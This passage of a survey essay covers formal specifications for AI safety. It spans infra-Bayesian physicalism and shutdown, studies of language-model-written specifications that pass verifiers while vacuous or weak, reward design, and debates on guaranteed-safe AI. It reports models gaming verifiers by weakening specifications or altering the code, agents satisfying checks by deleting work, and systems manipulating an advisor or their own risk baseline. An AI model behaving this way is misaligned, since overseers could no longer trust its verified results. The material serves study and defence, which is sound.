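The proof replaces "every environment" with "every environment in which the advisor avoids traps", so the original requirement remains unsatisfiable. If the class also included environments with an advisor who always chose the wrong door, the agent could not tell good advice from bad, and the new requirement would be impossible to satisfy too. With an advisor who picks the right door 90% of the time, the regret at the doors is 0.1.

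Like the Vigilance clause in shutdown instructability, the assumption about the advisor makes Kosoy's theorem depend on a person making good decisions. Someone applying the theorem would also have to check that the agent cannot make the assumption false, for example by misleading the advisor about what is behind a door.

### Agents that must prefer existence

AIXI treats itself as outside the world, sending in actions and receiving observations. Kosoy and Alexander Appel wanted a theory in which the agent is part of the physical universe. In their theory, an agent's loss depends on which computations the universe runs. For example, if an agent cares only about its own experiences, its loss depends on which inputs the universe runs its program on.

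The formal version starts with a set of possible answers to every mathematical question the agent cares about. Suppose the question is 7 × 9. The universe runs this computation if the physical world is consistent only with the answer 63, which means that something in the world, perhaps a calculator or a grid of objects, depends on the answer. If the world would be the same whether the answer were 16 or 42, the universe does not run it. Kosoy and Appel defined the bridge transform, a function that turns beliefs about physics and mathematics into beliefs about which computations the universe runs.

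They proved that these beliefs are always one-sided. The agent can be certain that the universe runs a particular computation, but never that it doesn't. This is sensible because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further computations. But the agent is also infra-Bayesian, which means it holds a set of probability distributions instead of one and judges each policy by the worst of them. So whenever it would be worse for more computations to be running, the agent allows for that possibility.

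In a comment on the post, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent hates the red room so much that it would rather not exist than be in it. The losses in the table's middle column are made up for illustration. The last column gives the worst loss among all cases that contain at least the same experiences.

| Experiences | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
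|---|---|---|
| neither | 5 | 10 |
| green only | 0 | 6 |
| red only | 10 | 10 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

The agent was meant to prefer experiencing nothing (loss 5) to the red room (loss 10), but it acts as if they were equally bad. Whatever losses we put in the middle column, having fewer experiences never lowers the loss in the last column. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

It rules out many preferences that people seem to have. The destruction of the universe has to be the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, even if everyone in it suffers. For a selfish agent, death has to be the worst outcome and extra copies of itself can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this works against getting a selfish agent to shut down.

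They found the problem themselves and published it with the theory. They offered four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- No agent can be sure that death is really the end, so an apparent preference for death may reflect a belief in some kind of afterlife.
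- The principle is right, and we should accept its odd consequences.

They also argued, while noting that this needed more careful analysis, that an AI that learned human preferences in this distorted form might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between destroying everything and a future worse than destruction, but something would already have gone terribly wrong if those were the only options. When a reader asked how the theory could represent humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy began her answer, "The short answer is, I don't know." In a review about a year later, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

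The theory had passed many sanity checks. Under the heading "Sanity test", Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform preserves the agent's original beliefs about physics and mathematics. They also proved that the theory agrees with the ordinary theory when there is a sharp boundary between agent and environment. But the monotonicity principle came from a property they wanted, that more detailed knowledge of the world should never add possibilities, so checking the theory against their list of desired properties could not have revealed the principle as a fault.

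The engineers' habit of asking for an example would have worked here. The sets involved are finite, so a tool like Alloy could have searched for an agent that prefers not existing to the red room and would have found none, though someone would still have had to think of running that search. Several readers commented that they could not follow the mathematics, which limits how much a theory like this can benefit from the critical outside reader whom Gerhart and Yelowitz recommended.

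### Removing the requirement

Kosoy later worked out a version without the monotonicity principle. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* set it out in full and credited her with all of the mathematics. This version replaces the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one. Roughly, it assumes that the universe does not run a computation unless the agent's beliefs contain a reason why it must. The agent can then be confident that nobody is in the red room, so it can prefer not existing to being there. A selfish agent can also care about its worst-off copy, or about all its copies, instead of only the best-off one as in the original theory.

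The new version keeps a rule that an agent cannot know the result of a computation unless the computation happens somewhere. The post proves that the conservative transform always produces beliefs that obey this rule and can produce any set of beliefs that does. Applying the transform a second time changes nothing.

One of the original properties fails, however, because an agent can now narrow down its beliefs and arrive at a possibility it had excluded. Suppose the only mathematical question is whether a certain large number is prime, and the physical world has only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing about the answer concludes that the universe does not run the computation. If the agent then becomes certain that the number is prime, the rule about knowledge requires it to conclude that the universe does run the computation. This could not happen under the original transform,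 because the agent always allowed for the possibility that the computation was running.

A footnote in the 2025 post gives this counterexample, with abstract labels instead of prime numbers. The footnote reports what software engineers call a regression test, a rerun of old checks after a change. Kosoy and Appel had predicted the failure in 2021, when they considered a similar way to escape monotonicity but rejected it because they expected it to interfere with learning.

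Whether it does is still open. The post calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the theory, and nobody has yet proved a regret bound for physicalist agents. The post also suggests listing the properties that a bridge transform should have and proving that only one transform has them all. Such a list would be a strong specification by Silva and colleagues' definition. Neither of the two known transforms would satisfy a list that included both the freedom to prefer nonexistence and the property that failed in 2025.

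## 2024 to 2026: specifications written by AI models

Kosoy and Appel wrote their own definitions, so they knew what the definitions were supposed to mean when an awkward consequence turned up. Language models now write formal specifications too, often together with the program and the proof. The verifier still checks that the program meets the specification, but perhaps nobody has compared the specification with what the user wanted.

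A model can pass the verifier by improving the program or the proof, or by weakening the specification. At the extreme, it can write the postcondition "true", which every program satisfies. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerusEval* that if verifier acceptance is the measure of success, a system that writes looser specifications can look better than one that writes good ones.

A proof can also become trivial by accident, through an assumption that looks harmless. Suppose a model writes a translator from Python into Lean, a language for theorems and computer-checked proofs, and proves that every translated program gives the same result as the original, assuming the original terminates. For a program meant to run forever, such as a web server, that assumption is false, so the theorem holds whatever the translator produces. Hoare's 1969 notation had the same gap, and he warned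 his readers about it. Someone who sees only a successful proof and the words "the translation preserves meaning" would not learn that the theorem assumes termination.

### What the verifier accepted

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods, all accepted by a verifier. Six language models wrote about 95% of the specifications, and two older tools generated the rest. The methods came from two public benchmarks, which contain 782 methods in total.

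Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. In more than half of those cases, the output was just the Java method with no specification, which the verifier accepted because there was nothing to check. For one combination of prompt and model, all 255 methods that the verifier accepted had no specification. In 5.6% of the accepted specifications, the model had changed the program, so the proof was about different code. Some of these also had no postcondition.

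Other specifications constrained the program, but too weakly. One was for a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model's precondition allowed only characters from "A" to "z" in ASCII order, and its postcondition required only that a lowercase letter produce some uppercase letter. A program could meet this specification by turning every lowercase letter into "Q" and doing anything at all with uppercase letters. The precondition also excluded "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly.

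To measure such faults, Misu and colleagues replace the body of the method with one fixed input and one fixed output, and have the verifier check only that case. For example, given the input "a" and the output "A", the verifier tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that the specification rejects it. They count only completed proofs. They then alter the output and repeat the test. These tests resemble the small proofs that Goldweber and colleagues wrote by hand, except that a tool produces the cases.

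By this test, 35.6% of the accepted specifications allowed at least three-quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones. The test is approximate. It uses five input-output pairs per method, and its results matched the judgments of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs.

The worst results came from Houdini, an older tool that is not an AI model. It starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. Its specifications passed verification for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark, a higher share than for any language model. But the verifier treats preconditions as assumptions and never refutes them, so Houdini keeps preconditions that contradict each other. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the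 precondition rejected every valid input the researchers tried.

Several models in this sample are old or small. In a later experiment by Misu and colleagues, newer coding agents wrote adequate specifications for 52% to 60% of the methods in the easier benchmark and 23% to 25% in a sample of the harder one. When the agents could also run the new test while they worked, these figures rose to 62% to 75% and 28% to 41%. The gain was statistically significant in three of the six comparisons. With the test, some agents got fewer specifications past the verifier, partly because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove.

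### Six models, 581 tasks

*Verus-SpecGym* gives the model an English description instead of a finished program. The model has to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The researchers turn each specification into a program that returns yes or no, and run it on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs.

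Many of these cases come from "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's solutions. Hacks are useful because they often target the case that a careless programmer forgets. A typical task has dozens of wrong outputs and about a dozen invalid inputs, and the model sees none of them while it works.

| Model | Passes every test | Fails only on cases it should reject | Other failures |
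|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 7.6% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 3.6% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 7.5% | 68.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 3.3% | 75.2% |

The middle column comes from subtracting published scores. It counts specifications that accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't, so a test suite of only correct examples would have passed them all. The last column combines errors in meaning with failures to produce valid Verus code, which were common among the three lowest-scoring models. Each model had a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per task, so the table understates what a model could do with more time.

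GPT-5.3-Codex could often write a correct program for a problem it had specified wrongly. The researchers asked it for ordinary Python programs for 187 tasks where its specification was faulty, and it solved 153 of them.

It was also inconsistent. In three separate runs, it wrote a passing specification at least once for 75.6% of the tasks, but all three times for only 34.8%. Someone without the hidden tests would have trouble telling the good attempts from the bad ones. Asking the model itself is unreliable, since GPT-5.3-Codex marked 49 as correct when it checked 191 of its own faulty specifications.

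### The pair (3, 6)

One Codeforces task asks for pairs of numbers that have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that forbids pairs in which both numbers are even. The task's requirement implies this condition, since two even numbers share the divisor 2, but the condition is much weaker. It accepts (3, 6) because 3 is odd, even though 3 divides both numbers.

For the numbers 3 to 8, the specification accepts a correct pairing, (3, 4), (5, 6), (7, 8), but it also accepts (3, 6), (4, 5), (7, 8). A program could match each odd number with any even number and still pass verification.

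Most of the checks described so far would miss this. The condition is not vacuous, because replacing it with "false" makes the proof fail. It depends on the output, so a tool that looks for unconstrained outputs would not flag it. Testing with right answers doesn't expose the fault either, because two numbers with no common divisor greater than 1 are never both even. Some wrong answers don't expose it, since the specification correctly rejects pairs such as (4, 6). The test has to include a pair that shares a divisor greater than 1 but is not two even numbers. An engineer who tried to prove that no accepted pair has 3 as a common divisor would have found the fault, but she would have had to suspect something of the kind to try it.

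Models also wrote specifications that rule out correct programs. For another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated postcondition about unions of intervals, which rejected correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 specified the same task correctly with a simpler description. In a task about n rectangles, the problem statement guarantees that at least n − 1 of them share a common point. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both left this guarantee out of the precondition. A correct program would then fail verification, because its proof needs that guarantee.

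### When the reference answer is wrong

Another way to judge a specification is to compare it with one an expert wrote. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues did this for 762 Verus tasks. They ran 18 combinations of model, prompt and generating system, which produced 13,716 files, each with a program, a specification and a proof.

Verus checked four implications for each generated specification. If all four hold, its precondition and postcondition are equivalent to those of the reference. One generated specification was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to belong to the collection, so a function given [1, 2] and [3] could return [9] and still satisfy it. Verus cannot prove that this postcondition implies the reference one, and the engineer can take that failure as a sign that the generated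 postcondition may be too weak.

They also ran each specification on sample inputs and outputs, and checked for preconditions that are always false and postconditions that are always true, two extreme faults that can be detected without a reference. Of the files that Verus accepted, 23.6% failed the sample cases. Of those that passed the sample cases, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Overall, 42.3% of the accepted files passed every check without a warning.

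Some of the other specifications may still be correct, because a failed proof may just need more help, or the reference may be at fault. Of the accepted files that the comparison flagged, 84.1% failed in a direction that suggests the model's specification required more than the reference did. The model's specification could be too strong, or the reference too weak. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references and judged 36 probably defective. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

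The two checks for extreme faults take little compute, but they miss less extreme ones. Suppose a specification requires an input x to be greater than 0 and guarantees afterwards that x is at least 0. If the program can't change x, the guarantee holds whatever the program does. Neither check raises a warning, because the precondition can be true and the postcondition, taken by itself, can be false. To catch this fault, a tool would have to check whether the precondition already implies the postcondition.

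*SpecRL* gives an example of a faulty reference specification used in training. The method findItem reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. Its reference specification required only that a matching item exists if the method returns true, so a program that always returns false satisfies it. The specification rejected only two of the eight wrong outputs prepared for this method.

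Training a model to write specifications at least as strong as the reference gave slightly better results. The model added the condition that the method must return true if the first item matches. This specification rejects five of the eight wrong outputs. It gets the full score because it is stronger than the reference, so covering the other items would not have raised the score.

*SpecRL* instead rewards the model for each wrong output its specification rejects. The tool runs the program on an input, records the result and changes it, for example from 5 to 100 for a function that should return the largest number in a list. The model's score, out of 1, is

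0.05 (readable) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of wrong outputs rejected)

Trained this way, a model wrote a findItem specification that rejects all eight.

Under this formula, the trivial specification "ensures true" verifies easily and scores 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify scores 0.20. The researchers therefore give zero to specifications with trivial clauses like this. When they removed the reward for verification, a small model learned to reject more wrong outputs (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but even fewer of its specifications verified than before this training. Rejection shouldn't be rewarded on its own, because a specification that rejects everything also rejects every wrong output.

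The results were still modest. On 232 Dafny programs not used in training, the largest trained model rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs with one attempt per program, up from 18.2% before this training. GPT-5.1, a much larger general model, rejected 19.6%.

### "Sound" and "complete"

These papers all use "sound", "complete" or both, but with different meanings. The table lists each paper's terms for the same four faults. The second column gives each fault's effect on the specification as a whole, which a stricter precondition weakens.

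| Fault | Specification as a whole | *Verus-SpecGym* | *VerusEval* | Misu and colleagues | *SpecRL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition accepts a wrong output | too weak | unsound | unsound | incomplete | incomplete |
| Postcondition rejects a right output | too strong | incomplete | incomplete | incorrect | unsound |
| Precondition excludes a valid input | too weak | incomplete | unsound | incorrect | incomplete |
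| Precondition admits an invalid input | too strong | unsound | incomplete | incomplete | unsound, if the program mishandles the input |

*VerusEval* uses "unsound" for specifications that are too weak and "incomplete" for those that are too strong, while *SpecRL* does the reverse. The other two papers judge each clause separately, so the same word can refer to a specification that is too weak or one that is too strong, depending on which clause is wrong. A reader therefore cannot tell which problem "most of the specifications were incomplete" describes without looking up the paper's definition.

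The disagreement arises because *SpecRL* checks the specification against the program, while *VerusEval* and *Verus-SpecGym* check it against the intended behaviour.

### Specifications that copy a bug

*SpecRL* treats the program as the truth, so if the program is wrong, it would count the correct output as one to reject. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 903 give wrong answers. Three models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, received the requirement in English and the program, but weren't told whether the program was correct.

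For a faulty program, a faithful specification ought to fail verification. Suppose the requirement is to return the largest number in a list, and the program returns the first number. Three specifications that a model might write are:

- The result is the largest number. Verification fails, which reveals the bug.
- The result is some number in the list. Verification succeeds because the specification is too weak.
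- The result is the first number in the list. Verification succeeds because the model has copied the bug.

The study found that models write specifications that let faulty programs pass, sometimes because the specifications are too weak and sometimes because they follow the program's mistakes. Prompting the model to work out the requirement before using the program did not fully solve the problem. The formal specifications were worse at predicting whether a program meets its requirement than an earlier method that reasons about the program in English. For correct programs, giving the model the requirement as well as the code did not raise the share of specifications that verified.

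To separate weak specifications from copied bugs automatically, the researchers run the faulty program on up to 40 tests while a tool checks for violations of the specification. Their published criteria class a specification that passed verification as weak if it allows most failing runs and rejects few correct ones. But "the result is the first number" never rejects a run of this program, so the criteria would also class it as weak. The distinction between the two groups is therefore doubtful, although both kinds are equally bad for someone relying on the proof.

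### Theorems with impossible hypotheses

Models also translate ordinary mathematics into formal theorems, which again raises the problem of contradictory axioms. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) ran into this problem when they used Lean to formalize a reference work on mathematical functions published by the US standards agency NIST.

The theorem concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions that describe how light bends around an edge. One hypothesis was about whether a list of zeros was complete, and another was about their order. A model translated the Lean statement back into English, and another compared the English with the original and judged it faithful. When the researchers reviewed the proof, they found that the two hypotheses contradicted each other.

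A simpler example, not theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose a theorem about a list of whole numbers, including negative ones, assumes that every whole number is in the list, and also that the list has a first entry and each entry is larger than the one before. Either hypothesis can be true on its own, but they can't both be true, because the first entry would have to be the smallest whole number and there isn't one. In English the two hypotheses read like a description of an ordinary sorted list, so a judge comparing two texts could easily miss the contradiction.

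This case led Mei and Douglas to add a vacuity check, which runs after the model has written a proof:

1. Take the theorem and its proof.
2. Replace the conclusion with an opaque proposition, one about which Lean knows nothing at all.
3. See whether the same proof still compiles.

If a proof still works after the theorem's conclusion is changed, the proof never used the conclusion. It most likely derives a contradiction from the hypotheses, and anything follows from a contradiction. This check resembles the replacement test from model checking. Mei and Douglas also try very simple proof methods on each theorem, since a theorem that such a method can prove may be empty.

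Whether the replacement check detects contradictory hypotheses depends on the proof. For example, a theorem might assume that n is less than 3 and that n is greater than 5. If the conclusion is that n equals 100, any proof has to use the contradiction, so it will still compile when the opaque proposition replaces the conclusion. If the conclusion is that n is less than 10, a proof can use the first hypothesis alone. That proof won't compile after the replacement, so the check gives no warning, even though the hypotheses are the same. Asking a tool to prove "false" from the hypotheses would cover both cases, although it might not find the contradiction for harder theorems.

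The full method combines the vacuity check with two model judgements and a numerical test that evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. It was tested on 471 statements from the project, 289 of them incorrect. The method accepted five of the incorrect statements, while GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 28. But the method also rejected 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5. Part of this difference is expected, since GPT-5.5 is one of the method's judges and a single objection is enough to reject a statement. The figures do not show how much the vacuity check contributed by itself.

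### Automated checks that pass when the work is missing

AI agents often have to pass an automated check before a system counts their task as finished. The check is a small specification of the work, and it can have the same faults as a formal specification. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes testing such checks by damaging the work on purpose and seeing whether it still passes.

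They call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is absent. For example, an agent can delete every file in a folder to satisfy a rule that no file there may contain an error. In a catalogue of 69 automated tasks, they found 47 faulty checks in code that had already passed review and shipped. One of these, meant to catch invented legal citations, was another case of antecedent failure. It searched the text using patterns built from its own list of known sources, so it missed any invented case that cited an unknown series of law reports.

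After repairs, the checks caught all 209 damaging changes in the test set. Bhardwaj and colleagues then tried new kinds of damaging changes without altering the checks, which missed 23.3% of them. The perfect score had mainly reflected repairs made for the original 209 changes. The same effect is likely to occur when someone improves a specification by repeatedly running the same mutation tool.

The paper acknowledges that its method misses one kind of fault. Sometimes a check is strict and the work is present, but the agent being judged supplied the value being checked. Damaging the agent's files does not reveal this, because the fault is in the checking code. The catalogue was also the team's own, so the count of 47 is weak evidence about other people's checks.

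### What each check needs

The strongest of these methods rely on something that already contains the right answer, or much of it:

| Check | What it needs besides the specification |
|---|---|
| Test cases in *Verus-SpecGym* | inputs and outputs that someone has labelled right or wrong |
| Altered outputs in Misu and colleagues and *SpecRL* | a program that is assumed to be correct |
| Proof of equivalence in *VerusEval* | a reference specification |
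| Back-translation in Mei and Douglas | the original text and a judge |
| Opaque conclusion in Mei and Douglas | a finished proof |
| Always-false and always-true checks in *VerusEval* | nothing |

There is usually no reference version of a formal alignment definition, and often no system that everyone agrees is safe. The checks in the last two rows still apply, but they would have missed the pair (3, 6) and most of the other faults in this section.

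Labelled cases are easier to get because a researcher can write them by hand. For the stop-button rule, a specification should accept the obedient agent and reject the blocker. The idle agent is harder to label because Carey and Everitt's definition accepts it, but Soares and colleagues' fifth desideratum rules it out.

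## 2024 to 2026: whether these practices carry over to safety definitions

Researchers who disagree about the idle agent cannot all accept the same specification. Some specialists in formal methods think most aims of AI safety are too vague or disputed to specify. Others treat writing safety specifications as an engineering task that has barely begun.

### Guarantees that depend on a world model

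*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees, which need three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

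The specification can be a limit on risk. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant gives the example of one catastrophe per millennium. The participant also describes how a system might meet a limit in the wrong way, by locking the world into a single harmless path. Suppose four futures, A, B, C and D, are equally likely without the system, and only D is a catastrophe. The limit is too weak as a specification because it allows the system to force A to happen, which removes the risk of catastrophe but also eliminates B and C.

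The participant's remedy is to compare the futures the system produces with those that remain after we remove the bad ones. Removing D leaves A, B and C with a probability of 1/3 each. If we measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a system that prevents only D gets a penalty of 0, while one that forces A gets log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

The example limit also has a scope problem. If it applies to each system separately, a thousand independent systems could all meet it and together still cause about one catastrophe a year.

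Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained why the programme had dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for this kind of work. General models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, perhaps with a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. He added that a proof checker would be much harder for models to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true only if someone other than the model sets the specification.

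In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. Ammann expects AI to do most of the proving, in which case "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that help people audit the specs and assumptions by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Engineers already use interesting witnesses and Alloy's example searches for this purpose. She also wants monitors that compare observations with the world model while a system runs. Such monitors might catch an omission like the moon at Thule.

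Dalrymple has become more cautious about guarantees. In an interview reported in Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he warned that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time and advised working on ways to control and limit the harm.

### The gap between the model and the world

Steve Omohundro, who wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe AI with the physicist Max Tegmark, wants to extend proof to physical machines. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), he wrote that he had met a lot of misunderstanding and scepticism about using formal models of physics and engineering this way.

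Andrew Dickson, one of the sceptics, argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. In 2021 the Perseverance rover landed on Mars with software that engineers had formally checked for internal bugs. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

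Dickson thinks biology is much further out of reach. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, a model would have to simulate trillions of human cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that the actual proposals were narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this would not require simulating a human body. The machine could, for instance, refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved database, and engineers could verify that it checks signatures correctly. But the guarantee would then depend on what people put in the database, because the machine would still accept an approved sequence that turned out to be dangerous.

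Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular program-testing tool Hypothesis, made a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each and the next. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers list the dangers directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

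Moving the problem can still help, because when designers write down their world model, other people can inspect assumptions they might otherwise miss. But a reader who doesn't think of the moon won't notice that it is missing from the model, so readers need the list of dangers that Hatfield-Dodds asks for.

If nobody can model the world exactly, a verifier can use a sound overapproximation, a model that includes everything the world might do and possibly more. A proof in such a model also holds in the world. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends that proposal against Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, one person thought it absurd to claim that non-vacuous models of this kind are feasible, and another asked how anyone would build one for human psychology.

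A chatbot might be required never to give a reply that leads a user to harm someone. A model of users that allows any reaction to any reply is certainly sound, but no reply can be proved safe in it. If the model instead assumes that users always react calmly, every reply can be proved safe, but the model is unrealistic. A useful model would have to exclude most harmful reactions without excluding any that can happen. "Vacuous" here describes a model too loose to prove anything, whereas in model checking it describes a proof that succeeds too easily.

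A more modest plan avoids these problems by using formal methods only for ordinary software. Engineers would verify the programs that contain an AI system and those that protect power grids or networks from it. They might also let the system affect the world only through code proved to meet a specification they wrote. The plan leaves human values out of the specification because a system under strong pressure to score well would exploit any gap in a formula for those values. The specification can still fail to match the world, since an attacker can use a channel it omits, such as timing, so verification is one layer of defence among several.

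### What makes something specifiable

The company Galois does formal verification for clients. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* lists five traits that the most useful specifications tend to share. Compilers and small operating-system kernels have them naturally, but most systems do not. A comparison with definitions of shutdown, which the article doesn't discuss, gives a mixed result:

| Trait | Definitions of shutdown |
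|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | often |
| Easy to reason about | in small models |
| A clear boundary between inside and outside | no, if the agent can build other agents |
| Broad agreement that the system should match it | no, since researchers want different things |
| Stable when the system changes | unknown |

Even familiar technology can lack these traits. Galois spent several years trying to formalize PDF, the document format. PDF has a published standard, but each program that reads PDFs also tries to repair faulty files in its own way. For most files in a large collection, the team could not say whether the file was good or bad. The finished specification did not describe how existing programs behave or how they should behave.

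Galois also says that when it asked clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they often had not thought about the situation and did not know. Developers of a safety definition can expect the same answer when they ask people about unfamiliar agents. The computer scientist Robin Young goes further, arguing from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete.

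*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed specification of human values is enough for robust alignment, based on three older problems. Facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale. And an AI system changes the world, which can change what the words in its specification mean. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If it later learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, the original specification does not distinguish these from accurate ones.

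Spizzirri argues that continually updating the specification would not solve the problem, because the system still optimizes for a fixed target between updates and new data about preferences is expressed in the old vocabulary. Specifying how to resolve conflicts between values, instead of the values themselves, would not solve it either, according to Spizzirri, because people disagree about that too.

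Spizzirri also cites Alur and colleagues' result that tiny changes in an environment's probabilities can change which behaviour is best under a rule that must hold forever. For example, "always safe" holds with certainty if the chance of an accident at each step is exactly zero, but if the chance is one in a billion at each independent step, an accident is certain to happen eventually. No finite amount of testing can distinguish the two cases.

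The argument is strongest against attempts to specify everything people value. A rule about shutdown or a particular pathogen doesn't need a common scale for liberty and equality. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor. For autonomous systems, Spizzirri instead proposes letting their values keep developing through contact with people, but concedes that checking such a system would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification.

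Miranda (2026) is more optimistic in *Asking the Right Question*, and wants a verifier to check the answer while a person checks the question. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but its statement is short: for any whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If a computer has checked the proof, a reader needs to check only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions.

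That reading still has to be careful, because a formal version that covers only n = 4 would be a much easier theorem, and the computer would accept its proof too. Miranda writes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is "worse than no proof at all".

Mathematicians already agree on what the statement of Fermat's theorem should mean. Miranda suspects that even love could be formalized in a rich enough language, but doubts that people can let a machine decide what they want. If Miranda is right about both, a short safety definition would make disagreements easier to see, but people would still have to settle them.

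### Testing a limit on added risk

The practices from software engineering can be tried on the kind of specification that Ammann describes, an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. One simple way to write it is

P(harm | the system acts) ≤ P(harm | the system does nothing) + ε

where ε is the added risk that people are willing to accept, say 0.001.

The simple vacuity test does not work here, because "harm" appears on both sides. Replacing it with an event that always happens makes both probabilities 1, and replacing it with one that never happens makes both 0, so the inequality holds for every system either way. Armoni and colleagues handled repeated signals with a free variable, which here means asking whether the inequality would hold for every event. It does only if no event is more than 0.001 more likely when the system acts than when it does nothing. This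 test flags an idle system, and also a chatbot whose world model contains only users who ignore its replies, since the chatbot has no effect in that model.

A system that meets the limit at every action can still add far more than 0.001 to the total risk, so the natural putative theorem that it adds at most 0.001 is false. If doing nothing is harmless and each of 1,000 actions adds an independent risk of 0.001, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The limit may be reasonable for a single action, but it has the wrong scope for a system that takes many actions.

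The absurd program test turns up a system that makes doing nothing dangerous. Suppose the system takes control of a hospital's ventilators, so that doing nothing would now carry a 90% chance of a death. A careless action with a 50% chance of a death then satisfies the inequality. The system has raised the risk it is measured against, much as the robot in the maze made its own assumption false. Measuring the risk of doing nothing from the moment before the system took control would fix this example, but the designers would have to choose that moment.

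These tests took only a few lines each because the formula is short and its faults are easy to recognise. Other practices need more:

| Practice | What it needs | What safety definitions usually offer |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity test | a model that satisfies the specification | a small model, if any |
| Specification coverage | a system that engineers accept as correct | no system that everyone accepts |
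| Search for examples | a finite model, and someone who can recognise a bad example | small models, and disputes about the examples |
| Mutation of the specification | a proof that a computer can rerun | mostly proofs on paper |
| Second formulation | another definition of the same aim | several definitions, often with different aims |
| Putative theorems | a statement that ought to follow | usually several |
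| Absurd program test | someone who can imagine a bad system | always available |

Coverage is the hardest of these practices to carry over. The request circuit was correct, so when flipping a signal broke no rule, this suggested that a rule was missing. With a toy agent that may be unsafe, a behaviour that no rule constrains could reflect a gap in the specification or a fault in the agent. Researchers can still measure coverage on the obedient agent, but the result applies only to that agent and its small world.

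The proofs are a more temporary obstacle. To test a change to a definition, a theorist has to recheck every step of the argument. If someone translates the theorem and proof into Lean, a computer can try hundreds of changes. The translation would need its own check for contradictory assumptions.

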